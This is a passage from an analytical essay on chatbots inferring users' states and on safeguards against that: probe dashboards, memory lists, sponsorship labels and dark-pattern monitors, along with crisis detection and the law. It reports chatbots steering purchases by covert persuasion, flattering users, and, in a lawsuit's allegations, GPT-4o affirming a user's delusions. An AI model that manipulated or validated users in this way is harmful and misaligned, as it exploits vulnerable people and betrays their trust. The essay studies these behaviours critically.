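A company can't simply display a user model that exists only in a neural network's activations. Asking the chatbot what it assumes about the user is unreliable, because language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead read the activations directly in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. Their prototype, TalkTuner, used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model that is now several generations old.

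The researchers had language models play users of different ages, genders, levels of education and socioeconomic status in 13,900 invented conversations. At the end of each conversation they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last word. They then trained linear probes, which are about the simplest classifiers there are. For each category, such as "adolescent", a probe calculates

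p = σ(x · θ)

Here x is a list of 5,120 activations from one layer of the network, θ is a list of weights learned in training, and σ turns the weighted sum of the activations into a probability. On invented conversations held out of training, the best probes were 98% accurate for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for status.

The same idea can change the model's picture of the user. The researchers found a direction v in the activations that corresponds to a category, and pushed the activations along it while the model was writing its answer:

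x′ = x + N · v

N sets the strength of the push. The researchers tested this on 30 questions for each attribute, setting the user to opposite values such as "older adult" and "adolescent". GPT-4 then matched the answers to the settings correctly 93% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one case, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but it said no direct flights were available when the researchers set the user's status to low. Someone who received only the second answer would have had no reason to suspect that their apparent income had affected it.

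TalkTuner shows the four attributes beside the chat, with a percentage for each. Users can "pin" an attribute at 100% or 0% and have the chatbot answer again. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the profile was right 78% of the time on age, gender and education, well below the figures for invented conversations. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

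Participants strongly wanted to see the profile (6.11 on a 7-point scale) and to use the controls (6.00). Nearly half of them found biased answers by changing the settings. One man who had asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary got an eight-day one when he set his status to low. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male was sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". Five people found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred.

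The dashboard was sometimes useful even when it was wrong about the user. It classified one man as a woman while the chatbot was recommending dresses to him, so he could see why the advice was bad and correct it. But ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of the profile. Accuracy is a poor basis for trust, because an assistant can infer a student's age correctly and still serve an advertiser's interests.

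The probes that were best at reading an attribute were not the best at changing it, so the percentage on the screen may not measure exactly what affects the answers. The study had few participants, and they were highly educated and mostly from science or technology.

TalkTuner deals with traits. Pinning an estimate to a fixed value suits a trait like gender, which doesn't normally change between one question and the next, but it doesn't suit confidence. A student who pins confidence to "high" at four o'clock may be lost by five, and the assistant would still treat them as confident. A control for a passing state would have to expire after a few minutes or let the student turn the estimate off.

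Later research has moved towards such states, but most of it has not tested controls on users. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) used probes to look for sentiment and emotion in LLaMA models. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a "Latent Mirror" that would let people inspect and change what a model represents about their goals, preferences and emotional cues. They could also suppress one of these representations and compare the answers before and after, which is how TalkTuner's users discovered its biases. There seems to be no published user test of a dashboard for confidence or fatigue.

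*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) showed users the chatbot's traits instead of their own. This may be more useful to someone worried about influence. A student whom the assistant is flattering would learn more from a dial showing that the flattery is increasing than from seeing that the assistant has correctly estimated their confidence.

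### Memory controls in current products

The nearest thing to a dashboard in a widely used product is ChatGPT's list of memories about a user, which the user can read, change and delete. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such memories from 80 regular users who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something, and ChatGPT had created the rest by itself. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same proportion in a set of 7,051 memory updates, and contrasts it with the statement in OpenAI's help pages that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers".

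The contrast is a little unfair, since OpenAI also explains that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. Users do have control, but mostly after the details are saved, and it depends on them checking the list.

Dash and colleagues classified 52% of the memories as psychological. One example was a note that a user feared failure, especially in major career decisions. The category is broad and includes preferences, plans and knowledge, so a note that someone hopes to learn Italian would count. OpenAI's policy is not to store health information unless the user asks, yet 35% of participants had some in their stored memories. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o did the classifying and agreed with human annotators only about 74% of the time.

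Deleting a memory also doesn't stop the system from drawing the same conclusion again. Monteiro and colleagues distinguish memory, which stores what a user has said, from inference, which goes beyond it. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot to polish a sick-leave email, mentions a fever and adds that she can still send a client some documents tonight. The system might store the fever as a memory and infer that she feels pressure to work while ill, which she never said. She can delete the memory, but the system may draw the same inference from the next email she asks for help with.

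Monteiro and colleagues showed people inferences from their own chats, linked to the messages behind them, and the participants were more often curious than distressed. They were uncomfortable mainly when an inference misrepresented them, or when it was right but they wanted to keep it hidden or saw no reason for the system to know it. Some wanted a wrong inference corrected or removed, while others accepted an accurate one but wanted to restrict who could use it. A single delete button doesn't meet all of these wishes, so the study assistant would need separate controls for making an estimate, keeping it and passing it on.

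Another approach is to prevent the inference. Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what a message would reveal about its writer and suggests a more discreet wording. In their tests, over 94% of the reworded messages no longer linked the user to the sensitive information, and the meaning of the request stayed much the same. This is promising for hiding facts such as an illness, but it can't do much to hide cognitive states, because rewording a message doesn't change the student's pauses or rising pitch.

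### Labels on sponsored suggestions

Disclosure requires less effort from users than a dashboard does. The company tells them that it has an interest in their choice, and they can discount its advice accordingly. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can do this. In the experiment, 528 people in the UK talked to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 for up to ten minutes and then said which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would buy. The researchers chose at random which novel the assistant would promote. Their instructions to participants said that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, but not which book it was promoting.

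About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had promoted the other book. Afterwards, 61% correctly said that it had tried to influence them, and nearly all of them could name the book it promoted. Yet they too were more likely to choose that book. The effect seemed somewhat smaller among them than among those who had noticed nothing, but the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.09).

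This doesn't quite show that people who recognise a sales pitch follow it anyway. The researchers asked about influence only after participants had chosen, and offered a £2 bonus for the right answer. Some participants may have worked out what the assistant was doing only when the question made them think about it, when it was too late to resist. The purchase was also hypothetical.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) made the choice more realistic. Its two experiments had 2,012 participants, all regular readers of e-books, who each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495, believing they would receive it. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five leading models. In the labelled version, participants read a warning that the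 chatbot would promote some products, and saw the word "Sponsored" beside those products.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Score for identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
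| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Choosing at random would have given about 20% in the first column. The second column shows, on average, what share of the books a person named as promoted really were promoted, with anyone who noticed no promotion scored as zero. When the chatbot was persuading without labels, only 22.3% of people noticed any steering.

The labels doubled the identification score but lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The labels may still have had an effect, because the published standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. The labelled and unlabelled groups also took part two weeks apart, so the researchers did not assign people between them at random. Even a fall of 12 points would have left nearly half of the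 participants choosing a sponsored book.

In defence of labels, these shoppers may have had no reason to resist. The catalogue came from lists of the decade's best books, and the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average. People in all five groups were about equally likely to keep their book when the researchers offered them a dollar instead. Perhaps shoppers saw the label and reasonably chose the book anyway because it appealed to them.

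However, two results count against this defence. When the researchers later explained the whole experiment, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in both the labelled and unlabelled groups. People had apparently not learned everything they would have wanted to know from the labels. Disclosure also failed to weaken the chatbot's influence in the investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues, where following the advice could clearly be a mistake.

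The chatbots' persuasion techniques help explain why labels are weak. Salvi and colleagues found that descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than descriptions of the others. The techniques most closely associated with success were adding caveats about the unsponsored books and describing them flatly. The researchers didn't control when the models used these techniques, so the association may not be causal. But if it is, labelling the sponsored book doesn't address these techniques, because the label doesn't tell users that the chatbot has undersold the other books. In the labelled version, the models also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

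The second row of the table suggests that separating recommendations from commercial aims would be a better safeguard. Putting sponsored books first in a chat, with neutral descriptions, had little effect. The large effect came when the model giving advice also had the goal of selling. Salvi and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to keep the two separate. ChatGPT's ordinary advertisements are closer to the neutral version, as long as OpenAI keeps its promise that they don't influence answers. An agent sponsored by a business is closer to the persuasive version, and this experiment gives little reason to expect that a label will protect the business's customers.

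### Warnings during the conversation

Unlike a label, a warning can respond to a particular message. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, an animated dog that sits next to a chat window and barks when a separate language model detects a dark pattern. The model checks each exchange for five kinds: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in topics the user never raised, and harmful advice. The dog names the kind it suspects and asks a question to prompt reflection, but doesn't tell the user what to do.

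In August 2026, the researchers reported a test with 150 people in the US, who used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and to prepare a presentation on social media. The chatbot's script called for ten dark patterns, each followed by a decision. For example, it praised one hotel warmly and gave the other a single plain sentence, although the first was more expensive and had lower ratings. Participants could click a flag on any message they found suspicious. There were 30 people in each of five groups:

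| Group | Followed the steered suggestions |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of one | 59.3% |
| Warnings that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warnings made a statistically significant difference. Of the people who saw them, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those who had no help. The researchers had expected requiring a written reply to work best, since it forces people to stop and think, but it showed no clear added benefit. Writing a reply may even have distracted people from the message they were supposed to examine, but the researchers did not measure attention, and the difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance.

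Warnings did not make people measurably more aware of manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants flagged nothing. The flags probably understate what people noticed, because flagging was optional and people had little reason to flag a message the dog had just warned them about. But people's ratings of how much manipulation they had met were also similar with and without help. They may have changed their decisions without clearly concluding that the chatbot was manipulating them.

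It is less certain that they changed their decisions for good reasons. In the successful group, the dog barked at about 13 of the 28 messages, including about four scripted as innocent. People who hear a bark at about every other message may just become more reluctant to accept anything. The script also included decisions without dark patterns, but the published results don't compare how often the groups accepted the suggestions in those decisions, so they don't show whether the warnings made people more discerning or just more suspicious.

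Steered suggestions can also be good ones. A sensible idea that came with a compliment counted as manipulation if the participant accepted it, which may partly explain why flattery had the highest rate of compliance, at 77%. The hotel is better evidence because the promoted choice was worse on price and ratings. However, none of the choices cost participants any money, and people might examine a real booking more carefully.

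### The monitor as a second persuader

Poonsiriwong and colleagues worry that a monitor like theirs is itself a layer of persuasion if it changes how people read another system's messages without making them more aware of what is happening. Whoever controls the monitor could make it warn users about a competitor's hotels but not a partner's. The researchers therefore want independent auditors to check the monitor as well as the chatbot.

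A good warning differs from a sales pitch because it can lead the user to a reason. "The other hotel is cheaper and has better ratings" gives the user something to check, whereas a warning with no explanation has to be taken on trust. AI Watchdog's warnings fall between these two, since they name a suspected tactic and include a question about the message. More specific warnings would be easier to challenge but also longer, and the evidence from the required written reply suggests that demanding more of people's attention may not help.

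The monitor also has to read everything. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people rated their conversations with chatbots as sensitive or highly sensitive. In their experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the steered suggestions and less likely to report manipulation. These correlations were modest, and the researchers measured trust only afterwards. But a company that ran such a monitor for millions of people could learn which of them heed warnings, and a manipulative seller would want that information.

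For this reason, the researchers argue that the monitor should run on the user's own device. The conversation would then not have to go to a second company, and nobody could assemble a central list of gullible users from the warnings. The prototype doesn't yet work this way. It sends each exchange to the researchers' server, which runs a 70-billion-parameter model that is too large for an ordinary phone. They chose an openly downloadable model so that others could replace it with a smaller one. A replacement would need testing, since the nine open models the researchers tried agreed with the script between 40% and 92% of the time.

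Running the monitor on the user's device solves only part of the problem. It hides the conversation from the monitor's maker but not from the company that runs the chatbot. It also doesn't guarantee fair warnings, because running a biased classifier on a phone doesn't remove the bias. Users would still need someone independent to examine what the monitor detects, what it ignores and whether it sends its results to its maker.

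### Strengthening users' own judgement

People can also protect themselves without a monitor. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how members of a large Reddit forum deal with flattery from chatbots. Some tested ChatGPT with ideas they knew were bad, or compared its answers with other chatbots' answers. Others wrote standing instructions asking for more critical replies. These methods are sensible, but people who discuss flattery online have already noticed it, so the study can't show how many users never do. Some people dealing with trauma or isolation wanted the affirmation. A warning system should probably let them turn off alerts about compliments while keeping alerts about hidden selling.

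Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose teaching such habits more systematically. They call this *boosting*, which means giving people skills and simple rules they can use by themselves, as opposed to arranging their choices for them. Their aim is to strengthen metacognition at four points:

- **Before starting:** decide whether the AI is acting as a tool, an adviser or a friend, and whether a mistake would be costly.
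- **When an answer feels convincing:** ask for the strongest counterargument.
- **Over a long exchange:** treat repeated rephrasing of the same question as a signal to stop or to look at alternatives.
- **Before acting:** make an independent check, and wait a while if the stakes are high.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have not tested these proposals as a package. The closest thing to a test is the AI Watchdog experiment, where briefings lowered compliance by about 12 percentage points, but with 30 people in each group the researchers could not rule out chance. The briefings also taught people to recognise manipulative tactics rather than giving them rules for what to do.

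That difference may matter, because recognising a tactic requires people to notice something that most participants in these experiments missed, while a fixed rule needs only an obvious trigger. If the student decides never to buy anything during a study session, the rule works even if they don't know that the assistant has detected their fatigue. The third of the four points is harder to follow, because people tend not to notice gradual changes in their own thinking, especially when they are tired. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues therefore suggest relying on outward signs, such as rephrasing a question, rather than vaguely resolving to stay alert.

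However, rules of this kind shift work onto the user. A company that times its offers for when customers are tired shouldn't be able to answer complaints by saying they could have made a rule against buying. A rule against purchases also wouldn't protect the student from flattery, because flattery involves no payment at the time.

### What still depends on the company

The evidence on awareness and the evidence on behaviour favour different safeguards, and these also differ in how far users have to trust the provider:

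| Safeguard | Effect on awareness | Effect on behaviour | Dependence on the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile dashboard | Helped users find biased answers, in a study of 19 people | Changes the chatbot's answers; effect on users' decisions unknown | High |
| Memory list | Lets users who look see what the system has stored | Effect on users' decisions unknown | High |
| "Sponsored" label | Doubled the identification score | No significant change | High |
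| Dismissible warning | No measured change | Cut compliance by 18 percentage points | Low if independent, but users must trust the monitor |
| Users' own rules | Untested | Untested as a package | Low |

The dashboard depends on the provider because only the company that runs a closed model can read its activations. The company could display four harmless attributes and leave out an estimate of fatigue without the user knowing. Labels have the same weakness, since the company decides which suggestions to label. Outsiders can sometimes check. Dash and colleagues could study ChatGPT's memories because European privacy law let users demand their own data, and people can compare the answers a chatbot gives to users described in different ways. These checks cover what a company stores or what its chatbot writes, but not everything the system infers.

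An independent monitor needs less cooperation, because the text of the conversation is already on the user's screen. But it has a serious weakness with systems that respond to cognitive states. A program that looks for flattery or biased descriptions would probably find nothing wrong with the opportunistic study assistant, because the problem is when the assistant makes its offers. To detect that, someone would have to compare the timing of the offers with the assistant's estimates of the student's state at those moments, and the company may be the only one with both records.

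## When inferring a user's state is meant to protect them

Most of the limits considered so far would have companies infer less about their users, but a company can also wrong people by refusing to infer anything. Suppose the student breaks off from a question about friction and types that after the exam nobody will have to worry about them any more. A human tutor who understood this remark and went back to friction would fail the student badly. A company that built its assistant to ignore such remarks would also fail the student, and saying that the student never agreed to have their mood assessed would be a poor excuse.

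A chatbot company may need to estimate a user's state or age just to avoid harming them. A bookshop has no duty to work out which of its customers are suicidal, but a chatbot writes back, and a reply that is harmless to most people can harm someone in a particular state. Encouraging a bold plan helps many users but is dangerous for someone in a manic episode, a period of abnormally high energy in which judgement suffers and some people develop delusions. A romantic role play that suits an adult is wrong for a twelve-year-old who gave a false date of birth.

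### A user who disclosed his diagnosis

Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) sets out his allegations. He first used ChatGPT for things like meal plans and powerlifting advice, and by autumn 2024 he had told it his diagnosis and medication. In February 2025 he had a manic episode on a flight. On 1 March he told ChatGPT that he thought he was "the son of man" but was also "worried that I'm just in a crazy delusion".

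ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, allegedly answered that he was describing a spiritual awakening and that doubt was part of the journey. Over the next few weeks it allegedly told him he was not deluded and spoke to him as Jesus. At the end of March he attempted suicide. According to the complaint, the chatbot had encouraged him and did not direct him to help, even when he indicated he had overdosed. He survived and spent almost two weeks in hospital.

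In *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow*, Brinsa reports that OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filing. Brinsa expects the two sides to fight over causation. The episode on the plane came before the worst of the conversations, so the man's illness might have become worse anyway.

The complaint against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature built a "psychiatric profile" of Lines that served to keep him talking. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems, which already scored messages for risk, should have recognised the crisis. Objecting to both too much and too little use of what OpenAI knew about him is consistent, because the complaint is about the purpose of that use. But the quoted chats support the second allegation better than the first. A model that tends to agree with users could have produced the same replies from the same stored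 details, even if nobody designed it to exploit a diagnosis.

The lawyers also argue that GPT-4o probably responded badly in about 73% of critical mental-health conversations. That figure comes from a test of an early version of GPT-5 on conversations OpenAI chose for their difficulty, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

Much of the alleged failure had little to do with inference. Lines had stated his diagnosis, and when he worried that he was deluded, he was trying to check his own thinking. A good reply would have helped him do that, for instance by suggesting that he describe these beliefs to his doctor. A chatbot also doesn't need to detect mania to avoid claiming to be God, since it shouldn't claim that to anyone. According to the complaint, ChatGPT refused in October 2025 when Lines asked it to speak as a divine being. The refusal shows that a simple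 rule for all users can remove some of the danger. His lawyers take it as proof that OpenAI could have prevented the delusions all along, but a change made in October doesn't prove what was possible earlier.

When a person discloses a diagnosis, a system should use it for the purpose they had in sharing it, usually to get better advice, and should not treat every later message as a symptom. Someone with bipolar disorder who asks about scripture, for example, may just be curious. Inference becomes necessary when the warning sign is a pattern, such as weeks of growing use, lost sleep and increasingly grand claims, which the person may be the last to notice.

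### What the law requires companies to notice

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, defined as those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator *knows* that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. This wording gives operators little reason to estimate users' ages, because those that don't will know of fewer minors and have to send fewer reminders.

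From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Nobody can tell from this number how many referrals went to people who were in no danger, or how many people in danger received none. An earlier draft, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have required regular independent audits. Lawmakers replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some support after this and other changes, according to a later legislative analysis. The final law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define them.

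China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, require much more detection. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Educational software that doesn't do this is exempt, so the study assistant probably would be too. When users show extreme emotions, providers must offer calming messages and encourage them to seek help. If a user seems about to attempt suicide or suffer a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

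Chinese providers must also identify minors and may not offer them virtual partners or relatives. When users show signs of dependence, providers must show them a pop-up reminder that the chatbot is an AI. They must also remind all users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. This second reminder depends only on how long someone has been using the chatbot, so it protects people without judging their state of mind.

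Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the rules sort vulnerable people too crudely and should take users' mental condition into account. This would protect people like Lines, whom rules for children and the elderly don't cover. But a company can give extra protection to users with a mental illness only if they disclose the illness or the company infers it.

American states are considering many more such duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Its categories include detecting harm, checking ages and limiting what companies collect and share.

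### What ChatGPT tries to detect

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that in August 2025 the family sued OpenAI, alleging that it could have identified and stopped dangerous conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published the same day, OpenAI acknowledged that some content had got past its safeguards, usually because a classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". The company then began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before answering, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

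OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two estimates correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI cautions that such rare events are hard to measure and that its estimates may change substantially.

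The company also reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory responses to difficult mental-health conversations by 65%, but it didn't give the rate before or after, so the number that remained is unknown. Even when a system recognises a crisis, the right response may be unclear. Clinicians judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to carry warning signs from one conversation to another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger. In OpenAI's tests, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note can affect how ChatGPT treats the person in later conversations.

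ChatGPT estimates age from behaviour too. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the account's age, the usual times of use, patterns of use and the user's stated age among its signals. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a person discusses. The estimate can override a stated date of birth, and when the system is unsure, it applies the protections for teenagers. OpenAI accepts that some adults will get the teenage version so that it misses fewer children. It concedes that the prediction is "not perfect", but gives no error rate in either document.

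### When most alarms are false

OpenAI acknowledges that a system that catches a useful share of rare emergencies must tolerate some false alarms. An invented example shows how many there can be. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations involves a person in danger. A detector has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 90% of those conversations, and 99% specificity, so it correctly leaves alone 99% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, the results would be:

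| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are right, or about 8%. In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that involve danger, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of alarms that are right is:

s·p / [s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

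For half the detector's alarms to be right, its specificity would have to rise from 99% to about 99.9%. Checking messages one at a time makes the share of false alarms even higher. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so at 99% specificity, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be right.

An alarm with an 8% chance of being right can still justify a response. In the example, the detector wrongly flags about eleven people for each person it flags correctly. A response therefore does more good than harm if the average benefit to a person in danger is more than eleven times the average harm to a person who isn't. Gently asking how someone is, or mentioning a helpline, easily passes this test, since at worst it usually just irritates them. Calling the police would probably fail, because it would send officers to 999 people who didn't need them, and an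 unexpected visit can be frightening or even dangerous.

A mild response can also provide the evidence for a stronger one. Suppose the assistant asks everyone it has flagged whether they are thinking of harming themselves, and 80% of those in danger give a worrying answer, compared with 5% of the others. That leaves 72 people in danger and about 50 who are not, so the assistant would be right about roughly 59% of them. It could then urge these people to call someone and offer to help them do it. The other 18 people in danger would have hidden it, but they would still have received the milder response.

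Disclosed information helps in the same way. If 1 in 50 conversations with people who have disclosed bipolar disorder involved a manic episode, about 65% of the same detector's alarms about mania would be right. This is a good reason to consider a disclosed diagnosis when responding to later warning signs. But the people who have been most open about their health would also face more alarms as a group, and if those alarms led to police visits or locked accounts, others would learn not to disclose their own conditions.

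Some users say directly that they are in danger, which is stronger evidence than an inference from their behaviour. If a user writes that they have just taken an overdose, the assistant should urge them to call emergency services at once.

### Limits on what happens next

An estimate that someone is distressed would also be useful to a seller, so permission to make it for the person's protection should not include permission to use it for anything else. OpenAI's safety summaries come close to this standard. The company keeps them for a limited time, uses them only for serious safety concerns and doesn't intend them for personalisation. By contrast, the complaint describes a single memory that held Lines's diagnosis and also shaped the friendly conversation that kept him coming back.

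However, "safety" can include more than protecting the user. The summaries also cover signs that a user may harm someone else, and OpenAI may extend similar methods to biological and computer security. These may be good uses, but they protect other people from the user, so the company can't justify them by the user's own interests. A person who confided in a chatbot for help may also come under suspicion.

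A ban on reusing protective inferences for advertising should make one exception, for using them to show less advertising. OpenAI, for example, shows no advertisements to accounts that it predicts belong to under-18s. A sensible rule would let a company use signs of distress, dependence or youth to reduce its commercial influence over a person, but never to increase or redirect it. This rule matters most for dependence, because the users a company identifies as most attached are also those it could most easily persuade to stay.

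China's rules partly address reuse. They bar providers from sharing users' conversations with third parties without consent, from training models on sensitive personal information without separate consent, and from making addiction a goal of the service. But the full text, translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), does not explicitly ban providers from using signs of distress to choose their own advertisements.

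A company should also use the mildest response likely to work. A helpline number is very mild, but it may do nothing for someone whose delusion the chatbot has been reinforcing for weeks, a point Brinsa makes about the Lines case. The first effective step in that case might have been to stop the role play, which would do almost no harm to a user who is well.

People also need a way to contest a wrong inference. An adult whom ChatGPT has classified as a teenager can prove their age by giving a company called Persona a selfie or, in some cases, an identity document. Persona deletes the images within seven days and doesn't pass them to OpenAI. This corrects the mistake, but the person has to reveal more about themselves because the system misjudged them.

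An inference of distress is harder for a user to contest, because no document can disprove it. If a user explains that an alarming passage is from a novel, the assistant should normally accept this and continue, perhaps leaving a helpline number on the screen, since someone in danger might give the same explanation. Complaining afterwards can't undo a call to a relative, so the company should tell the user before it contacts anyone, unless the delay would be dangerous.

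### Surveillance and paternalism

To find the few people in danger, a company has to examine everybody's conversations. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI admitted its age checks are "a privacy compromise for adults" but called them a worthy trade-off. The chatbot has to process every message anyway to answer it, which is a good defence of a check that affects only the next message and leaves no record. It is a weaker defence of storing labels, and weakest for having staff read conversations. In the invented example, staff who read every flagged conversation would read the private messages of 999 people who were in no danger.

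Surveillance can also fail to protect users if it makes them stop confiding in the chatbot. Strict limits on storing and reusing data would reduce this risk only if users believed the company followed them, which is another reason for the independent audits that California dropped. A rule that applies to everyone, such as a timed reminder or a refusal to pose as a god, is better than detection when it works nearly as well, because it creates no record of anyone's state.

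One objection is that such protection is paternalistic, because adults are entitled to be sad, devout or eccentric without a company intervening. In interviews by Meng and colleagues, people with mild cognitive impairment often resented this kind of protection. Meng and colleagues also found that apparent gains in safety sometimes came from shifting work to caregivers. China's requirement to phone an emergency contact could likewise shift work to families. It could also expose a user to a relative who is causing the distress.

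One reply is that a person in a manic episode may be temporarily unable to pursue their own aims. According to the complaint, Lines had committed to regular treatment, so a chatbot that suggested calling his doctor would have supported a choice he had already made. This reply justifies such suggestions and a refusal to reinforce the delusion, but not letting a company decide that an unusual religious belief is an illness, particularly when most of its alarms are false.

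People can settle some of this in advance, while they are well. OpenAI announced plans in 2025 to let users add trusted contacts. A user with bipolar disorder could go further and write down which signs the assistant should treat as warnings, such as messages all night about a divine mission, and whom it may then call. The user would choose the contact. Chinese law leaves that choice only partly to the user, because it requires everyone to supply a contact or a guardian. If the user becomes manic and tries to cancel the agreement, a short delay could protect the earlier decision, as with the student's block on social media.

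## What the law forbids and what it leaves open

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general rule against inferring people's cognitive states or using those inferences to steer them. Several laws cover parts of the practice, and whether they apply can depend on details such as whether an assistant analysed a student's voice or typed words. If a company detects a student's exhaustion and doesn't promise to use the estimate only for the student's benefit, or breaks that promise, the student has to rely on these laws.

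### Manipulative techniques under the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices. Its bans on manipulation, on exploiting vulnerable people and on inferring emotions at work or in education have applied since 2 February 2025. Lawmakers added further bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). These concern "nudification" apps and child sexual abuse material, and the older bans are unchanged (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). A company that breaks an Article 5 ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

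The ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if all of the following are true:

- The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- The result causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

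The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Commission interprets "manipulative techniques" broadly. They can exploit "situational factors that make individuals more susceptible to influence", which fits timing an offer for when a student is tired. They also include influence that people notice but can't resist, so the frank seller, which tells students they are tired and then makes its pitch, is not safe just because it is open. The manipulation doesn't have to be intentional. The Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques because training on human feedback rewards them, as happened in experiments by Williams and colleagues. A company has a defence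 if the behaviour was incidental and the company took appropriate precautions.

One of the Commission's examples closely resembles the opportunistic study assistant. In it, a system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation, whereas it calls openly analysing customers' emotions to give them better support persuasion.

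A regulator would also have to show that the company intended the technique to distort people's decisions, or provide good evidence that the system can distort them. Such evidence is still missing for offers timed to a person's fatigue. Regulators normally consider the average member of the targeted group, but the Commission lets them consider a specific person when manipulation is highly personalised.

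### How much harm is significant

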